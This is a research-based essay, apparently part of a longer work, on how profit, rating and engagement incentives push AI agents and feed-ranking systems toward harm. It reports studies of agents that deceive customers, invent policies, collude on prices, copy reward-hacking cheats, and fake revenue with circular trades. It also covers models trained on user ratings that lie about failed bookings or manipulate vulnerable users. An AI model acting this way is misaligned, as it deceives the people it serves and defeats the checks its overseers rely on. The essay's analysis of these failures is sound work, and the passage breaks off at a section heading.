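El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to win over customers, voters and readers. In the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty customers who read both pitches and chose one. It based each customer on a short character sketch, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the other. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on the pitches.

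They did the same with campaign speeches written from candidates' biographies and social media posts written from news articles. Each time, they instructed the model to stay true to the source. The table gives the results for the variant with comments. Evenly matched sides would each win 50% of the time.

| Market | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | What the researchers counted | Before training | After training |
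|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Figures absent from the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Figures absent from the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Figures absent from the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Figures absent from the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |

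In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After training, the pitch said it was made of soft and flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different variants of the training. The 14% is Llama's relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran their automated check three times on each set of pitches, and two of the three runs gave 2.54% both before and after training, so the increase could easily be noise. Qwen's misrepresentation also rose, but the seller gained hardly any extra customers.

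Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated customers were described only by age, sex, education, income and the type of area they lived in. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every check after training gave a higher rate than any check before it. With this audience, though, invented figures in election speeches did not increase on average.

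Training on winners can produce small increases like these even if false claims help only slightly. If 2% of pitches contain a false claim, and these beat honest pitches 60% of the time, about 2.4% of the winning pitches will contain one. El and Zou made only one pass through the winners. If a company repeated the contest ten times, and the model copied the mix of winners exactly each time, the share would reach about 11%. The unethical optimization principle predicts the same pattern for whole business strategies.

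Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. Only 38 people made these choices, about 24 each, and the statistical test treated every choice as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

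The comparison also ended when people said which description made them more likely to buy, so none of them received a watch case that wasn't silicone, returned it and left an angry review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims. A company that counted returns and repeat purchases would measure results over a longer period, which would probably help here.

AI companies restrict some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

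### A year of running a vending machine

A model can also misbehave when profit appears only in its instructions. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs, had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They asked the models to maximise profit, and neither told them to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. In some runs, four agents competed in the same market and could email one another.

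Some agents refused refunds by telling customers that defects were normal product variation, and some cited company policies that did not exist. Three competitors formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

The agents also paid a fee for the tokens they used, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing refund decisions carefully to dismissing most requests, often without reviewing them. The profit figure included the token fee but took no account of whether a customer deserved a refund. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, set a record on Andon Labs' vending test while ignoring refunds, breaking truces and fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven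 AI Risks* (2026).

Soltes and Jung collected examples of misconduct but did not measure how common it was. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20 runs of the competitive version. The researchers had a language model classify 2,583 emails between agents, and checked factual claims against the simulator's logs. They found a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat in 12.6% of the emails. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. When the researchers repeated the analysis with models from two other companies, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. They counted only what agents wrote to one another, so the study gives no comparable figure for refunds.

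Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct he and Jung observed "was not an accident". Li and colleagues' evidence on intent is more mixed. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false statements of fact, many of them about past payments. The false claims about payments could have been deceit or carelessness. The agents could have checked all 137 of them against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day.

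Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 218 flagged emails and could confirm a bad intention in only 33. The true number may be higher, since they had only summaries. Most of the confirmed cases involved collusion, which is hard to commit by mistake. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to join it in charging $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water.

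The share of bad emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and the models that made more money did not consistently send a larger share. An agent was more likely to send a rival a bad email if that rival had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Agents whose revenue was falling did not send detectably more bad emails.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

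Agents on the same team can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat against its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

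Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat tells other agents that cheating is allowed and shows them how to do it. Rejecting the cheat would remove the permission, but agents could still see the working code.

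Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next.

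Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Still, a razor company could easily create similar conditions. Suppose one of its sales agents tells a customer that a razor is nearly sold out when the warehouse is full, and the company's software records the message as a success because the customer bought the razor. Other agents that consult those records will see a message that worked and drew no objections.

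### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

Chatbots commonly let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can store the rated conversations and use them to train the model to give more answers like those users liked and fewer like those they disliked. The developer can then release the new version, collect more ratings and repeat the process. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes those that earn more reward more likely.

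User ratings are free for the developer, while professional annotators have to be paid. But people often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they know how the advice will turn out, so the rating is a proxy for their welfare over only a very short period.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran this cycle with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained version of Llama that gave few harmful answers. Within a few rounds, it behaved badly in all four of their test settings.

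In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the model learned to provide it.

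At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Most approved of sound advice, and a minority approved of harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2%, the model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

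Harmful encouragement can raise a model's approval score even if only a small minority of users approve of it, because the model can treat them differently without losing approval from anyone else. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. The razor seller's AI sends offers to single men for the same reason, as distinguishing between customers raises its score. But a discount doesn't harm a single man, whereas this model exploits people who are easily led.

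The manipulation would also be hard to catch. The developer would see approval rise from 98% to 100%. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no one from the vulnerable group. Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both methods helped in some settings and backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

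The experiment made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in real life. The researchers had a language model write a background for each simulated user, hinting that the vulnerable ones were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. A real person may be sensible about money and gullible about medicine, and a chatbot won't usually be given a description of their character. But a real chatbot may have months of conversations to learn from.

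### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

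The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is the company's diagnosis rather than an experimental result, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A trial that measures whether people like a model is badly suited to detecting flattery, because people usually like being flattered. The ratings had the same weakness, so the good trial result was little reassurance about them.

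### Companion apps and the lawsuits over ChatGPT

Companion apps let people talk with an artificial friend or partner, and the companies that run them usually have a commercial interest in keeping users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In a sample of 1,200 farewells, roughly two in five replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving.

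The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment, a difference that an engagement figure would not show.

The study does not establish what caused the apps to behave this way. The clingy replies could come from training on engagement, a designer's instructions, or the model's imitation of the many clingy lovers in fiction. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently do without them. If a razor company owned a companion app, the app might keep men single as well as a dating app could, but the men would have less reason to shave because they would go on fewer dates.

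Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

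Even if the states prove that ChatGPT gave these answers, they will not have shown that a reward for approval caused them, because a model can also give dangerous medical advice when it has the facts wrong. To distinguish the two explanations, the states would need evidence about the training, such as a comparison of versions trained with and without user ratings.

### Wouldn't a modern model know what the company meant?

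Some people who work with current models think the razor story describes an older kind of AI. The program that drove its boat in circles had only a score to guide it. Language models have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and can usually interpret even vague instructions as intended. A model told to sell razors would not take that as permission to interfere in customers' love lives. On this view, a model that breaks the rules in a test is often responding to a hint that the people in charge want it to.

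In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had language models run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents only had to maximise profit, the researchers saw no misconduct. They then gave two competing coffee roasters a revenue target of $20,000 and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. They told these agents in the prompt that only revenue counted and that how to reach the target was entirely their decision.

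When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about $1,000 a kilogram, some 60 times the market price. Each could record about $30,000 of revenue, although neither had gained anything. Similar trades occurred in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused every such offer and told its rival that the sale would have "no real economic substance". Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning about audits or banning fraud, stopped the inflated trades.

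The agents falsified their accounts when the original prompt came close to inviting it, and stopped when the prompt no longer did. The models in the Harvard study had no instructions about conduct either, so some of them may have inferred that anything was allowed. A company that deploys a good model should therefore write down the limits it would normally leave unsaid, which takes almost no effort.

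The absence of misconduct without a revenue target is only partly reassuring, because the accounting rules in those runs already made circular trades mostly unprofitable. When Sugiura and colleagues set a profit target and removed one of these rules, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a single kilogram of coffee for $12,000. Such trades became rare once the rule was restored, but the agents understood the accounts well enough to find that they could still sell each other coffee at the highest price the rule allowed.

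Even after the ban on fraud, the agents pursued their revenue target by selling below cost, which was legal and followed the prompt. A company that wanted profit would still have been worse off. Better understanding by the agents would not have helped, because they had been told in the prompt that profit was irrelevant.

Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against it, but 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests was accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The rule still applied, but the added sentence defined what would count as success.

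Williams and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence against the objection. Their model gave mostly sensible advice before the training, and afterwards it still gave sensible advice to the 98% of users who wanted it. It could still distinguish good advice from bad, but the training had changed which users received which. A model with a better understanding of people would have been better at identifying the gullible ones.

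The effect of an instruction depends on how the model interprets it. A reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, even if the model could have told the developer that the behaviour was a mistake. The objection is therefore fairly strong when a company only tells a well-trained model to sell razors, but much weaker when the company goes on to train the model on its own sales figures or customer ratings.

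The training experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by the standards of 2026. Larger models may resist the effects of such training better, though the GPT-4o update suggests that size alone is not enough. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid also cites work in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A company can't assume that a model that behaved well in one test will behave well in another, or that its successor will.

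The objection also applies only to systems that read instructions. The software that ranks videos or selects who sees a careers advert generally works from predictions and prices, and takes no account of what anyone intended. The razor company could use a language model that treats customers well to handle its customer messages, and still own a dating app whose ranking formula keeps men single.

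## Does ranking by engagement give people what they want?

The formula that ranks matches on the razor company's dating app could look much like the one that ranks posts on X (formerly Twitter), which has published code for its main feed. For each post, a model predicts how likely a user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

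### Two posts about shaving

X added its ranking weights to the public code in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), an article for people who want their posts to spread, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link to the post.

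Suppose the software has to order two posts for one user, one mocking men with beards and the other explaining how to shave without cuts. The predictions in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Angry post | Shaving guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 6% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The angry post ranks first with twice the score, and predicted replies contribute 0.30 of its 0.34. If X surveyed 100 similar users, 60 might want more posts like the guide and only 25 more like the angry one, but the formula doesn't use survey answers. A reply is a reasonable sign of interest because it takes effort, but people also reply to insult the author.

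The order depends heavily on the weights. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports weights from a file published with Twitter's code in 2023. If the file is right, a reply was then worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet. With those weights, the angry post scores 1.66 and the guide 0.39. With the 2026 weights, a 1% chance that the user copies the guide's link would put the guide ahead.

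Users can also press "not interested", which has a large negative weight. An X user who reads each release of the code puts the weight at −43.2 in August (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). If the user has a 0.6% chance of pressing it on the angry post and a 0.1% chance on the guide, the scores fall to 0.08 and 0.13, and the guide ranks higher, even though the user is very unlikely to press the button on either post.

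The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* points out that platforms change their weights often. Mick says that the weight on "not interested" has since gone to −55.72. He also says that X now has labels for posts that fish for replies, so its engineers evidently don't think every reply is a good sign either. Predicted replies to those posts may no longer count, though he could not confirm that this part is switched on.

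### Eating the whole bowl

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still misread them, because it can observe only what they do, not *user welfare*, meaning how well off they are. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. His host may conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl, while he is hoping that she will take it away.

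In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post. The thoughtful self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the researchers treat its wishes as what the person really wants. The thoughtful self benefits from each post for a while, after which more posts only waste time. But the user can't leave until a post fails to grip the impulsive self. The chance that a post grips it is the post's *moreishness*, *p*.

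Suppose his real interest lasts for *N* posts on average, each of these is worth *v* to him, and the time he spends on any post would be worth *W* to him elsewhere. An average session then lasts *N* + *p*/(1 − *p*) posts and leaves him better off by *N*(*v* − *W*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*). If this second figure is negative, he stays away. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| What the feed is like | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
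|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts 10 posts, nothing moreish | 10 | 10 |
| Interest lasts 15 posts, nothing moreish | 15 | 15 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, *p* = 5/6 | 15 | 5 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, *p* = 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, *p* any higher | 0 | 0 |

A company that started with 10-post sessions could reach 15 posts by offering better posts or more moreish ones. Better posts would raise the user's benefit by half and more moreish ones would halve it, but the company would see the same session length. If it kept making the feed more moreish, sessions would be longest at exactly the point where the user gained nothing from them. Just past that point he would quit altogether, which would baffle a company that had assumed his long sessions meant he was content.

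A moreish post may also be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when moreishness and value rise together, engagement and welfare can both increase for a while before they diverge, much as revenue and true utility did in the ten-unit example.

### Lawrence of Arabia

If clicks mislead, a company might rank by what people say is good for them. This can fail too. A researcher who co-wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

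*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes each item by two qualities. *Enrichment* is what the user really gains from it, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. In the model, people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item afterwards than when they choose it. They can always do something else instead, and it matters a great deal what that alternative is.

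In this invented example, temptation has three-quarters of the weight when a user chooses and one quarter when he rates.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull when choosing | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Gambling on another site | 0 | 7 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

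Suppose the user will gamble unless something on the video service tempts him more. A service that ranks by ratings recommends the documentary, which tempts him less than gambling, so he gambles and gains nothing. One that ranks by clicks recommends cat videos, which he watches for a gain of 2. The science show would have been the best recommendation, because it is tempting enough to keep him from gambling and he gains 6. But if he would otherwise study, the documentary is best, because it won't keep him from studying.

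Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 users and 250 items. When the alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the service, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by ratings. The researchers' own method, which takes the alternatives into account, did best in every test, but the simulated users behaved as the method assumes. Another test used real film ratings but simulated clicks.

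They say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people have more or less consumed a post by the time they see it. An unappealing post on X or Facebook can't lead someone to gamble in quite the same way, so asking people what they want to see may work better there.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person, hiding them from view while it collected them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed both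 sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each tweet, how it made them feel and whether it was political.

Overall, people liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly better than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political choices less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. These percentages are rough, because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent.

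A larger difference was in how angry the political tweets were. Participants judged the people who wrote the ones picked by the engagement ranking to be angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves by 0.37. The researchers had expected the engagement ranking as a whole to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought Twitter wanted people to come back. It made people a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

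Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service than the chronological one. Kleinberg and colleagues' moreish feed would have roughly this effect, with people spending more time on tweets that are hardly any better. But the findings on time spent and tweet quality come from different groups of users, and people could also read for longer because each tweet is slightly better.

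Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger and more happiness than those in the engagement ranking. Fewer came from the other political side, because people were less keen to see those. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common.

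The third feed might have looked different with more tweets to choose from, since the engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

### Paying people to stay away

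People can like most of the posts they see and still wish they spent less time looking at them. In a field experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, to test whether a break would do them good (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020).

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, which some people spent with family and friends and others spent watching television alone. They knew less about the news but reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group and valued it less. Some had probably overestimated how much they would miss it. However, the comparison included only people who were willing to leave for about $100, so it provides little evidence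 about those who valued Facebook most.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for evidence of weak self-control among about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants could set daily time limits for their own apps, which reduced their use by about 16% even though nobody paid them to set limits. People who already used their apps only as much as they wanted to would have no reason to restrict themselves. Other participants were paid to use certain apps less, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

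The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on their economic model, so it is less certain than the effect of the time limits. They also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model foresees his weakness and never opens an app that will leave him worse off, but someone who underestimates that weakness might open such an app every day.

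An app can make people worse off even if they have perfect self-control. Suppose a student would be happiest if nobody used TikTok. Compared with that, she is $20 worse off if everybody uses it, including her, and $70 worse off if everybody except her uses it, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. (The amounts are invented.) Someone would have to pay her $50 to leave on her own, and economists would normally count that $50 as TikTok's benefit to her. But she would pay up to $20 for everyone to leave, including herself.

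In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this among American college students, with real money at stake. TikTok and Instagram both made students better off on the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023). Students live close together and share a social life, so the pressure to join is probably stronger among them than among middle-aged razor buyers.

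None of these experiments changed how a feed ranked its posts. People might benefit just as much from a break from Facebook if it showed posts in chronological order, and a student could feel trapped on TikTok while enjoying every video. The experiments still show that how much people use a service can overstate how much they benefit from it. A company that judges its ranking by time spent relies on that measure.

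### What can be said for engagement ranking

Nobody can read everything, so a service has to put posts or products in some order. A personal order is often more useful than a common one, as when a shopper sees the blades that fit his razor at the top of the page. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers. Economists usually infer such gains from what people choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues question that inference. But people think harder about a purchase than about a click, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that personalised ranking benefits people in online shops and weaker evidence that it does so in free feeds.

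Recommendations can also improve the average outcome while leaving many people worse off. Uğurel and Yabe simulated people choosing where to go in their free time. Ordinary recommendations improved the average trip, but 40% of the simulated people had a worse trip than they would have picked for themselves, and 44% had a better one.

For real feeds, Milli and colleagues' overall result gives this defence modest support, though their result for political tweets does not.

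Defenders can also question survey answers. Someone may tell a researcher that he wants fewer angry political tweets because that is the respectable answer, but still enjoy them in private. Milli and colleagues could not rule this out, but their participants were willing to ask for tweets attacking the other side, which suggests they were not trying very hard to look virtuous. The objection is weaker against the other experiments, because Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's participants restricted their own phones, and Bursztyn and colleagues' students made choices that could cost them money.

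A company that annoys its users may lose them, so it has a reason to correct its mistakes. In the earlier Facebook experiment, less problematic content meant more engagement, so the company's interest matched its users', and there may be more such cases. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. It concludes that signals other than engagement could improve results for both platforms and society, but that this potential is largely unrealised, partly because the data are scarce and hard to use. Fear of losing users has evidently not been enough to overcome these obstacles.

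People's behaviour suggests that this fear of losing users is a weak safeguard. Most of the people Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid to leave Facebook went back, although they used it less. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied stayed on platforms they wished did not exist. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave only when the feed has used up all the benefit they got from it, so a company can make them much worse off before it loses anyone.

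Fear of losing customers would restrain the razor company less on its dating app than in its blade business, because a man looking for a partner has to use the app that other single people use.

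## Has engagement optimisation caused serious harm?

Critics blame engagement ranking for harms including mass violence, political hatred, radicalisation and mental illness among teenagers. Some of these claims spread before there was much evidence for them. In an early post urging people to work on aligning recommender systems with users' values, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that the systems were extremely addictive and harmed relationships, thinking and politics.

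A commenter looked at the four links cited for that claim. Two led to news articles and one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, which might be due just as much to email. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument, that work on recommenders would help researchers align more powerful AI.

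They had also estimated that people lose a million years of healthy life a year to existing recommenders. But they got this figure by taking 100 million years of use per year and assuming that better recommendations would improve that time by 1%. The commenter wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless, either. Several of the best studies have appeared since.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The campaign drove more than 700,000 people across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar’s Rohingya*. Anti-Rohingya posts had circulated on Facebook for years beforehand.

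A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that social media had played a significant role in Myanmar, where Facebook was the internet for most users. The mission said that an independent examination was still needed of how far posts had led to real violence, and it regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) concludes that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content inciting violence against the Rohingya. In its press release, Amnesty International (2022) said that Meta knew or should have known this and still failed to act.

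Meta has made a narrower admission, about moderation. In November 2018 one of its policy managers, Alex Warofka, wrote that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to foment division and incite violence offline. Moderation was certainly thin. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

The effect of ranking is hard to separate from the effect of Facebook simply being available, because Myanmar's army was among those spreading hate. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run pages and fake accounts, some of them devoted to pop stars. Followers of those pages would have seen the propaganda in a chronological feed too. Deadly violence against the Rohingya had also occurred in 2012, when few people in the country were online.

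Two pieces of evidence do point to the ranking. In 2014 Facebook supported a campaign against hate speech by giving users virtual stickers to post in reply to hateful content. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people, according to TIME. A formula that rewards replies, like X's, would probably have this effect.

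The other piece of evidence comes from internal files that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. According to one document, more than 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, came from Facebook suggesting it after a different video. Some of those viewers would presumably have found it anyway.

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee feeling rose on German Facebook, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. The pattern weakened during local internet and Facebook outages, so differences between the towns are unlikely to explain it. The study supports the claim that Facebook contributed to violence, but it doesn't show what the ranking algorithm added, because an outage removes both the posts and the ranking.

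There is good evidence that people used Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar and that the company responded badly, and some evidence that its ranking spread the incitement further. Nobody can say how much less violence there would have been with a different ranking, because Facebook never tried one there and compared the results.

### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", by which it meant activity between people instead of passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would be good for users' well-being. Internal documents suggest that staff were also worried because people had been commenting and posting less.

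Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, report that under the change Facebook gave a like one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30.

Facebook's researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, as was the case of the husbands who claimed to be single.

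Staff proposed fixes, and Facebook reduced the weight on predicted reshares for posts about health and civic matters to protect users' well-being. According to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change more widely if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, a measure Facebook had introduced to promote well-being.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that US partisanship had been growing for decades before the company existed. An executive added that people will find ways to exploit any ranking, which was why Facebook had a team working on the problem.

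That reply is consistent with the posts having become angrier. The documents are fairly strong evidence that the change rewarded hostile political content, although parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own hostility. They are much weaker evidence of an effect on voters' opinions, since a person can read angrier posts for a year without changing their mind.

### Changing the feed during an election

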